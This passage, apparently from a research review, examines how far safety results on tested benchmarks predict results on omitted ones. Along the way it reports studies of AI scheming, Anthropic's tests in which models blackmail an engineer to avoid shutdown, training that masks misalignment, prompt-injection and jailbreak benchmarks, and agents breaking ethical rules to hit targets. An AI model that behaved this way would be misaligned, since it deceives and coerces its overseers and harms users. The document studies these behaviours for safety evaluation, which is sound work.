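A safety case published by Google DeepMind gives some idea of how well this works in practice. In it, DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasons that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind tested for these abilities with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real situations, and the model did poorly.

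Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked how much more likely the results would be if each of two claims were true than if it were false. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the stronger claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They stated these judgments in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

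The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. More proxy tasks for stealth could not have addressed this doubt, because those tasks did not cover harm that occurs without stealth. DeepMind had listed several defeaters of its own, but the reviewers found neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor an explanation of why it was acceptable. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as research.

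### Putting numbers on confidence

A decision-maker may still want to know how confident to be in the whole argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate this for the part of their cyberattack example about the seven-day limit. That part has seven elements, all of which must hold. If the elements are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. For 95 percent confidence overall, each element needs a probability of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3 percent. If each element has a probability of 95 percent, overall confidence is about 70 percent.

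They also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5 percent make 35 percent, so the confidence is at least 65 percent. It is at most 95 percent, because the conclusion needs every element to hold. These bounds require no assumption about how the doubts are related, and are another case of partial identification. The figure of 70 percent assumes independence, which is doubtful here, since the same staff and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown.

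The product also falls when a team breaks its argument into smaller steps and lists its assumptions more fully, because each uncertain element added to the calculation lowers the result. A careful safety case can therefore score lower than a careless one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues conclude that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument or finding its weak points, but not as absolute measures of confidence. They cite an interview study in which only one of 19 practitioners had a positive opinion of quantitative methods and 13 had negative ones, so practitioners seem to be at least as sceptical.

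The probabilities for the individual elements also need a source. Barrett, Fox and colleagues gave 50 copies of GPT-4o mini different expert roles and asked how likely eight defeaters were to hold, showing them each other's answers between rounds. For seven of the defeaters, the average estimate was between 62 and 73 percent, and ten repetitions gave similar results. This agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because all 50 "experts" were the same model and could share the same mistakes.

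### When the range is too wide to settle a decision

Critics of bounds have long complained that they are too wide to use. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when people do not answer a survey. By 1977 Cochran had played down the idea because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. A company that learns its model's unsafe rate is between 3.2 and 23.2 percent might have the same objection.

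Manski answers that if defensible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they cannot draw as strong a conclusion as they would like. Choosing a stronger assumption just to narrow the range would not give the company any more knowledge.

A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, compared five ways of calculating scores from the same results on AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 between 1.1 and 3.8 percent of the time, against Gemini 2.0 between 14.1 and 66.7 percent, and against GPT-4o mini between 19.7 and 57.1 percent. The order of the last two depended on the method, but Claude was the most resistant under all five. Someone choosing the most resistant model would not need to know which method was right. However, these ranges come from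 scoring choices, and untested hazards could easily produce wider ones that overlap.

Another approach is to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the company can tolerate an overall unsafe rate of up to 10 percent. The tested part contributes 3.2 points, so the untested part could have a rate of up to 34 percent, or 8.5 times the tested rate. The team then has to defend only the claim that the untested rate is no higher than that, which is much easier than estimating the rate. But if the 10 percent limit applies to the omitted benchmark itself, the largest acceptable multiple is 2.5, and the fourth benchmark has already exceeded that.

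When the range leaves the decision open, it can help the team choose what to test next. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting which action the evidence supports, how much remains ambiguous, and which measurement to make next. In the example, a new benchmark that represented half of the untested use would narrow the range from 20 points to 10, whatever its result.

The company also has to decide what to do in the meantime. Releasing the model gives it a net benefit of 1 unit if the omitted rate is tolerable and −9 if it is not, while holding the model back gives 0. Under the maximin rule, the company would choose the option with the best worst case, which is to hold the model back. Under the minimax-regret rule, it would minimise its largest possible regret, the gap between its actual result and the best it could have achieved had it known the truth. The maximum regret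 is 9 for full release and 1 for holding back.

Manski shows that dividing a population between two options can produce a lower maximum regret than choosing one option for everyone. If the company releases the model to a tenth of its users, it misses 0.9 units of benefit when the model is tolerable and loses 0.9 units when it is not. Its maximum regret is therefore 0.9, lower than for a full release or no release. A limited release also gives the company a chance to collect the missing data. The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which is a bad assumption for a hazard such as help with a biological weapon, where one user could be enough.

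The company can follow these rules without choosing a probability, which answers the earlier argument that anyone who decides on a release must be relying on one. But the rules give implausible possibilities as much influence as likely ones, so a company with good evidence about the probability would be foolish to ignore it. Manski says only that such choices are reasonable, not optimal. The rules also require a list of everything that could happen, so they cannot account for hazards that nobody has thought of.

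### Motivated judgement

A team that relies on argument instead of a formula has more room to reach the conclusion it wants. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that developers who write safety cases for their own models often try to show that the model is safe rather than find out whether it is. They may, for example, choose a proxy task that is unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. The limit of three times worse would be just as easy to abuse, since a developer could choose whichever multiple made its model acceptable.

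Their remedy is three rounds of fault-finding, first by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not work on the argument, and finally by outsiders. The outsiders may be biased in the opposite direction, but the two biases should at least partly correct each other, as those of opposing lawyers do in court. There is some evidence that this helps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A person involved attributed the finding partly to the fact that the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The review of DeepMind's safety case also raised substantial new doubts, although six people spent only about a day a week on it for three months.

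Outside reviewers can only challenge what they can see, and a developer in a hurry may not wait three months for them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add that developers can now use AI to generate safety documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands the risks. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, and revise it when challenged. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them.

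Estimates are also open to motivated judgement. An analyst who wants a low number can choose a prior, a population of benchmarks, or a set of traits that favours one. That choice may be harder to notice inside a statistical model than in a written claim that the untested part is at most three times worse.

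## Why benchmarks are left out, and whether the choice biases the conclusion

The four approaches differ first in whether they assume that omitted benchmarks resemble included ones. A prediction interval assumes that they do, apart from chance differences. A conclusion limited to the suite does not require this assumption, a trait estimate requires it only for the traits the suite measures, and a bound allows for much worse results on the omitted benchmarks. Which approach is sensible depends largely on why the team left the benchmarks out.

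Statisticians treat this as a problem of missing data, and still use a classification that Donald Rubin published in 1976. Suppose ten benchmarks exist and a team reports five. Let X_obs stand for everything on record, including the five reported unsafe rates and facts such as each benchmark's cost. Let X_mis stand for the five unreported rates, and M for the pattern of which rates are missing. As *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) explains, Rubin's definitions concern the probability of M given the data:

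- The rates are missing completely at random if P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M), as when the team draws its five benchmarks by lot.
- They are missing at random if P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs). The omissions can depend on recorded facts such as cost, but once those facts are known, a bad result is no more likely to be missing than a good one.
- They are missing not at random if M depends on X_mis even after allowing for everything on record, as when the team drops benchmarks because the model did badly on them.

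The probability of what the analyst sees, which is the recorded data and the pattern of gaps, is

P(X_obs, M) = ∫ P(X_obs, X_mis) P(M | X_obs, X_mis) dX_mis.

If the rates are missing at random, the second factor does not contain X_mis and comes outside the integral, which leaves P(M | X_obs) P(X_obs). The analyst can estimate the unsafe rates from P(X_obs) and ignore how the team chose its benchmarks, provided the choice and the rates share no unknown parameters. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), this is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the selection process. Before 1976, researchers usually assumed that data were missing completely at random.

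### The same five results under different selection rules

The five benchmarks in the running example had unsafe rates of 2, 4, 3, 9 and 2 percent, averaging 4 percent. If the team drew them at random from ten, 4 percent is also a fair estimate of the average for the five it left out.

Now suppose the team left benchmarks out because of cost. In the suite, the benchmarks with rates of 2, 2 and 3 percent were cheap, and those with 4 and 9 percent were expensive. One of the five omitted benchmarks is cheap and four are expensive. The cheap benchmarks in the suite average 2.3 percent and the expensive ones 6.5 percent, so the estimate for the omitted five is (2.3 + 4 × 6.5) / 5, or about 5.7 percent. This correction is imprecise because it relies on only two expensive benchmarks. If the team had run no expensive benchmarks, it would have had no data for the correction.

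Finally, suppose the team ran all ten and reported the five with the lowest rates. Every omitted benchmark then has a rate of at least 9 percent, and the average over all ten is at least 6.5 percent. Apart from ties, each omitted benchmark is certain to be worse than all five reported ones, whereas under exchangeability the chance would be 1/6. A team that looked for problems and reported its five worst results would have the opposite bias.

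| How the team chose the five | Average of the omitted five | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 4% | About 4% |
| Mostly the cheap ones, with a correction for cost | About 5.7% | About 4.8% |
| The five lowest rates | At least 9% | At least 6.5% |
| The five highest rates | At most 2% | At most 3% |

The reported data are the same in every row. An analyst who knew that the team had reported its five lowest rates could add this to the log-odds model used earlier by treating the five omitted results as at or above 9 percent. A maximum-likelihood fit then raises the estimated rate for the median benchmark from 3.4 to about 8.5 percent and puts a typical omitted benchmark at about 17 percent. Five reported results are too few for a precise estimate, but knowing the selection rule changes the estimate substantially.

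A team can also favor good results without leaving out every bad one. Suppose 30 percent of a team's benchmarks show an unsafe rate above 5 percent, and the team publishes 60 percent of the results below that level but only 30 percent of those above it. High rates then make up about 18 percent of the published results and 43 percent of the unpublished ones. Because the published results include some high rates, readers might not notice the selection.

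An analyst cannot tell from the reported rates alone whether the choice of benchmarks biased the conclusion. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* notes that nobody can test Rubin's missing-at-random condition. Molenberghs and colleagues (2008), cited in *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018), showed that any model in which data are missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. Evidence about selection therefore has to come from outside the results, for example from records of when and why the team chose its suite.

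Knowing why data is missing may not settle which kind of missing data it is. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates all three kinds in tests of language models, lists safety refusals, slow connections and usage limits among the causes of completely random gaps. But its examples of gaps that are not random include items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms. Safety benchmarks often measure whether the model refuses, so treating refusals as random gaps would be a serious mistake.

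### Which hazards have benchmarks

Rubin's theory assumes that each missing value exists. This is true of an existing benchmark that nobody ran on the model, but not of one that nobody has built. Before a team chooses its suite, other researchers have decided which hazards to write tests for.

Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only predefined, known risks, often with fixed prompts such as a list of established jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers anticipate but do not fully understand, for example by altering prompts automatically. Five cover problems that are well documented in machine learning but seldom included in safety tests, such as failures on data unlike the training data. Only 72 of the 210 (34 percent) list the risks they leave out.

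Even a suite drawn at random from these benchmarks would mostly test known risks. Developers probably also work hardest on those risks, so models may do worse on others. But Yu and colleagues counted benchmarks without comparing unsafe rates, so their survey shows a gap in coverage but not how large the bias is.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, April 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, of which 165 are in English only and just seven are popular enough to count as community standards. The most visible benchmarks cluster around risks that are well established or easy to test, and Solanke finds that researchers often lack a principled basis for choosing among the rest.

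Each benchmark's language is recorded, so a team could adjust for it, as in the example of cost, but only if its benchmarks cover several languages. Gaikwad's translated prompts suggest that having only English benchmarks can matter. Benchmarks also differ in whether they include deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. A team that omits the jailbreak version therefore has good reason to expect that its model would do worse on it.

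Selection also takes place inside benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), the review of benchmark articles mentioned earlier, found that 12.3 percent of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets and another 27.0 percent took some, about 39 percent in total. The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0 percent. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used any random sampling. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it would handle larger numbers.

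These figures concern items, not the choice of a suite, and most of the benchmarks measure capability. But 42.6 percent of them reused data from existing benchmarks. Reuse makes benchmarks more alike, so an omitted one may well resemble those in the suite. It also spreads any weakness in the original items to the benchmarks that reuse them.

### Choosing a suite by popularity or redundancy

A team can choose its suite by a rule that ignores its own model's results. The developer InfiX AI tested such a rule in *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on its language model. The developer started with 44 candidate benchmarks and favoured those that appeared most often in 24 reports on other models. It then removed near-duplicates, along with rarely used benchmarks that measured poorly, leaving 23.

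InfiX AI compared each suite's ranking of models with the ranking from all 44 benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Its own suite scored 0.769, while 5,000 random suites with the same number of benchmarks in each subject averaged 0.782, and 90 percent of them scored between 0.615 and 0.923. A suite chosen by popularity alone scored 0.667, possibly because it kept all the near-duplicates.

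The mixed rule did about as well as a random draw. The suite chosen by popularity alone did worse than the average random suite but was still within the normal range, so this is only weak evidence that popularity biases rankings. The comparison covered only the 44 capability benchmarks, so it isn't evidence about any others. It also gives little reason to trust a suite that a developer chose after seeing its own scores.

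Leaving out a near-duplicate benchmark loses little information, but some rules for reducing redundancy also leave out the most unusual tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares ways to pick a few benchmarks that predict scores on the rest, and recommends picking those that best represent the others.

In one invented example, the candidates include three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a slightly noisy average of those two, and a test that correlates with none of the others. Smola's preferred rule picks one chemistry test and the average, and leaves out the uncorrelated test. This selection is efficient for predicting most scores, but in a safety suite the omitted test might be the only one that covers its hazard.

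### Which results developers publish

When Kaiyom and colleagues prepared HELM Safety in 2024, they checked which of their 24 models already had public results on its five benchmarks. Only 17 of the 120 combinations had a full, current result, and 13 models had no public results, even for an earlier version. The team then ran all 120 combinations. Comparing the public results with the new ones would be a useful test for selective reporting, but it would have to compare results within each company, because 16 of the 17 public results were for models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

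Stanford HAI found in its 2026 index that almost all leading developers published capability results, but that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety and fairness, "remains sparse". According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in the index's table with results on more than two of these benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. An empty cell means that Stanford HAI found no published result, so the developer may have run the benchmark privately or not run it at all.

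Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, most of them tests of capability. The scores covered only 7.6 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Popular models and popular benchmarks were over-represented, which violates an assumption behind the standard guarantees for methods that fill in missing scores. Researchers often check such methods by hiding some published scores and predicting them, but this cannot show how well the methods predict scores that developers chose not to publish.

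*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on developers' motives. It draws on 186 developer reports, 248 later sources and interviews with 10 people who work for model developers, and it covers social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental effects. Reporting on environmental effects fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that it was feasible. One interviewee said that companies report nothing on the subject because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that their organisation played down bias because of the political climate.

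These accounts make selective reporting plausible, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. But ten interviews is a small sample, and Reuel and colleagues measured how much developers reported, not whether the unreported results were worse.

### Innocent reasons for an omission

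Most benchmarks are probably left out for more ordinary reasons. A team that runs five of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue leaves out 190, and it can hardly have seen bad results on most of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Solanke found that 137 of the 195 benchmarks had unmaintained code repositories. Some of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they lacked staff, or that no meaningful test existed for the impact in question.

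A team may also leave out a benchmark because it is no longer informative. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 common benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to distinguish them well. If a team drops a safety benchmark because nearly every model passes it, the remaining suite will make the model look less safe than the full set would.

Leaving out a benchmark can bias the extrapolation if the reason for the omission is related to the result, even when the motive is innocent. Tests of agents that carry out long tasks tend to cost more than tests of single replies, and a model may behave worse in them. If it does, a team that omits these tests only to save money will underestimate the unsafe rate, just as it would if it had hidden bad results. Unlike a decision to hide results, though, cost is usually on record, so an analyst has some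 chance of correcting for its effect.

The timing of the choice helps to separate these cases. A team that fixes its suite before running anything, for example by preregistering it, cannot drop a benchmark because of the new model's result. But it can still leave out benchmarks on which it expects a bad result, perhaps because an earlier version of the model did poorly on them.

### Training toward the tested benchmarks

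Even a randomly chosen suite can stop representing the benchmarks outside it if the developer uses it to guide training. Suppose all ten benchmarks in the example originally had unsafe rates of about 8 percent. The developer picks five at random, trains the model on similar cases, and brings their average down to 4 percent. If the training does not generalize to the other five, their rates stay at about 8 percent, and the tested average understates them.

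*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in Anthropic's work to reduce what the researchers call agentic misalignment. The tests place a model, acting as an agent, in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases, averaged over three such tests.

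The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and using more of this data lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

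A released model showed a similar gap. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Scores on tested benchmarks can still predict scores on untested ones after training. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model to give thoughtful advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, but they produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) instead of about 85 million. The resulting model also did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's audit.

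One company ran the experiments on older models and relied on its own audits. The results still show that two models can reach similar scores on a benchmark through training that generalises differently. If the developer discloses which benchmarks resemble its training data, an analyst can treat them as a separate group, as with the cheap and expensive benchmarks. Without that information, a rate of 1 percent on a tested benchmark is a weak basis for predicting the rate on an omitted one.

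## Whether results on some safety benchmarks predict results on others

Results on the tested benchmarks can predict results on an omitted one only if the two are related. Researchers can check for this by running the same models on several safety benchmarks. If the results are strongly related, the benchmarks should give roughly similar rankings of the models by safety, roughly similar estimates of how unsafe each model is, or both.

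Most of the available comparisons measure whether benchmarks rank models in the same order. Hardy and colleagues' study of agent benchmarks showed that benchmarks can agree on the order without agreeing on the rates, which a company needs when it decides whether to release its own model.

### Four agent benchmarks that rank models differently

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure how often indirect prompt injection succeeds. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and counts how often it breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet it. Five of the models had these unsafe rates:

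| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

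The study measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94 percent of the time (p = 0.94). The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is (kW − 1)/(k − 1) for k benchmarks, was −0.2. An average of about 0.28 would have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak tendency to agree but probably not a strong one.

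InjecAgent could hardly rank the models, because ten of them resisted all 50 of its attacks. But its attack success rates were easy to predict. A guess of zero would be within 2 percentage points for 11 of the 12 models, although it would miss Llama 4 Maverick's rate by 42 points. Without InjecAgent, W recalculated from the published rates is about 0.19, still below the average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings.

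The AgentDojo results are odd, though, because every AgentDojo attack succeeded against three models that resisted every InjecAgent attack, and both benchmarks test the same weakness. Qin and Tong, by contrast, found that AgentDojo attacks on the older Claude 3.5 succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. The study's explanation is that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including hidden ones. The scores may instead be reversed, since the researchers calculated attack success by subtracting a security score from 1. Reversing the AgentDojo column would raise W for the three remaining benchmarks from 0.19 to about 0.61. There may be no such error, but the finding depends so heavily on the direction of one column that it needs a rerun before anyone treats it as strong evidence that safety benchmarks are unrelated.

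### Correlations from a handful of models

Small groups of models can also produce strong correlations by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work. Among the first seven models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a rank correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm. This looked like a trade-off between the two abilities, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

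Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance would produce if the two benchmarks were unrelated. Even with all 18 models, the estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation gives the correlation of +0.02 a 95 percent interval of about −0.45 to +0.48, and removing a single developer's models gives estimates from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. The larger comparison therefore removes the evidence for a trade-off but does not establish that the benchmarks are unrelated.

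A similar problem affects evidence against generalising from Gringras (2026), *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites this work as finding "near-zero cross-benchmark generalizability". But the October 2026 version of Gringras's paper estimates the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

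The interval is wide enough to support opposite conclusions. If all the error came from the choice of benchmarks, a reliability of 0.251 would mean evaluators need about 48 similar benchmarks to reach 0.8. At the top of the interval, three would be enough. Gringras says the study does not prove the true value is zero, and argues that this uncertainty is a reason not to base a release decision on one combined score. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to settle how well safety results generalise.

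### When only the scorer changes

Two benchmarks can give a model different results even when its behaviour is the same. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* describes a test of 13 open models on five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers. The researchers collected one response from each model to each prompt, then scored all the responses with every benchmark's scorer. Any difference between scorers on the same prompts therefore came from the scoring, not from the models' responses.

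On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97 percent of responses unsafe, while StrongREJECT's marked about 45 percent, HarmEval's 35 percent, HEx-PHI's 29 percent and JailbreakBench's 12 percent. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer seems to treat almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. A team that used one scorer's rate to predict another's could be wrong by 85 percentage points.

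Unsafe rates varied more across scorers than across prompts, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points, respectively. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so the researchers call this comparison suggestive.

Models in the middle of the safety rankings moved much more than those at the top and bottom. When the researchers left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished between models, Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination of prompts and scorer, and two models with their refusal behaviour removed stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model that its makers had fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine places. Including models with no refusal behaviour probably made the benchmarks agree more than they would on a company's release candidates, which are usually similar to each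 other.

Some scorers also have a middle category for responses that are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 small models (up to 4 billion parameters) on five benchmarks. For 16 of the models, GPT-4o labelled 55 percent of the HarmBench responses ambiguous. Counting those responses as safe gives an unsafe rate of about 7 percent, and counting them as unsafe gives about 62 percent.

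The order of the models also depended on how the researchers treated ambiguous responses. On HarmBench, a model's rank varied by 7.4 places on average, depending on whether they counted these responses as harmful, safe or something in between, or dropped them. On Simple Safety Tests, where GPT-4o labeled only 6 percent of responses ambiguous, it varied by 0.75 places on average. Rambling or off-topic responses were more likely to be labeled ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues note that larger models had far fewer ambiguous responses on another benchmark, so the problem is probably less serious for the most capable models.

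The form of the question can matter as much as the scorer. Gringras gave five models the same sycophancy items in two forms, and they scored 19.6 points higher on average when they wrote an answer than when they chose from a list. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 on the written one. The two forms also used different scorers, so the form, the scorer or both could explain these differences.

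The software around the model also affected scores. One common arrangement, which splits a question into smaller tasks and combines the answers, lowered Claude's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on identical sycophancy items. Claude helped build the test software, so Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the study. These results support the view that a team's conclusions should cover only the tests it ran, and they suggest that its description of each test should include the scorer, the question format and the surrounding software.

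The choice of summary statistic can reverse the sign of a correlation between two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues correlated 18 models' scores on R-Judge with their scores on a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The correlation was +0.41 when the R-Judge score was the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, but −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records that the model caught. A model that called every record unsafe would score zero on the first measure and 100 percent on the second.

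A team can remove part of this disagreement with little extra work. If it has saved its model's responses and has access to an omitted benchmark's scorer, it can run that scorer on the saved responses. Any remaining difference between the benchmarks then comes mostly from their prompts.

### When the hazard changes

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and checked whether this made them less safe, using the same scorer for four sets of harmful prompts. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful responses than before on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who reran only SORRY-Bench would think the model had become safer and would miss the increase in harmful responses on BeaverTails-Intent.

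Some of that difference may be noise. The original model's overall harmful rate was about 5 percent, and each of the two benchmarks had roughly 500 prompts or fewer, so each rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Scoring errors can also distort comparisons, even when the same scorer is used throughout. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and the scorer marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

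*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* tests more directly whether harms differ. It compares the correlation between different benchmarks' results for the same harm with the correlation between one benchmark's results for different harms. If results depended mainly on the harm, the first correlation should be clearly higher.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
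|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

For fraud and adult content, both correlations are high, as one would expect if a general tendency to refuse affected all the results, as the trait view suggests. For privacy, a benchmark's ranking of models predicts its own rankings on other harms much better than it predicts another benchmark's privacy ranking. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, one benchmark's fraud results would leave about 54 percent of the variance in another's fraud results unexplained, compared with 96 percent for privacy.

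The researchers matched the categories by label, so two sets of privacy prompts may contain quite different requests. Many of the prompts that scorers disagreed on most were borderline, such as requests to explain how data breaches expose personal information. A shared label is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same trait, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found with tests of refusal.

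Benchmarks that test closely related behaviour can agree well even when different teams built them. Wang and colleagues compared 19 models on AgentHarm and on a persuasion test, in which users try to talk a model out of refusing harmful requests. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, and their rank correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.97). R-Judge and InjecAgent, which measure something else, had correlations of only −0.11 and +0.21 with the persuasion test.

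AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks skill. A more capable model that attempted just as many harmful tasks could score much worse. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison, but it recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

Agreement was higher still within a single benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel service, rank roughly 88 to 96 percent of model pairs in the same order. The workplaces share a type of attack and a scoring method, and reversing all the scores would not change how well the rankings agree.

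Together these findings make it hard to treat all safety benchmarks as exchangeable. They fit better with a hierarchical model that groups similar benchmarks, or with a trait model for concrete harms such as fraud. But they don't make clear which group a new benchmark belongs to, and for harms such as privacy violations, the benchmark's name may not help.

### Predicting scores for benchmarks that a model has not run

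Researchers can test whether some benchmark results predict others by hiding some scores and estimating them from the rest. Smola did this with 11 collections of public scores, mostly from capability tests, to compare ways of choosing a few benchmarks. The predictions rely on correlations between benchmarks across earlier models. The measure of success is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average gives an R² of zero, and less accurate predictions give a negative R².

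How well some benchmarks predicted others depended heavily on how much data was available. With scores from 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, five well-chosen subjects predicted the rest with an R² of 0.92, and five random subjects did so with an R² of 0.89. A second collection had 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with about two thirds of the scores missing. One method of selecting benchmarks should have reached an R² of 0.756 there if the estimated correlations had been correct, but it actually reached −0.085. Safety teams are probably closer to the second case, since most of the studies of agreement between benchmarks have fewer than 30 models.

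Smola also left whole groups of benchmarks out of the selection process. The selected benchmarks then predicted scores on the missing group no better than randomly chosen ones. Choosing a suite to represent the benchmarks a team knows about therefore gave no extra help with a kind it had left out. The tested benchmarks may still have carried information about the missing group, since random choices often predict quite well.

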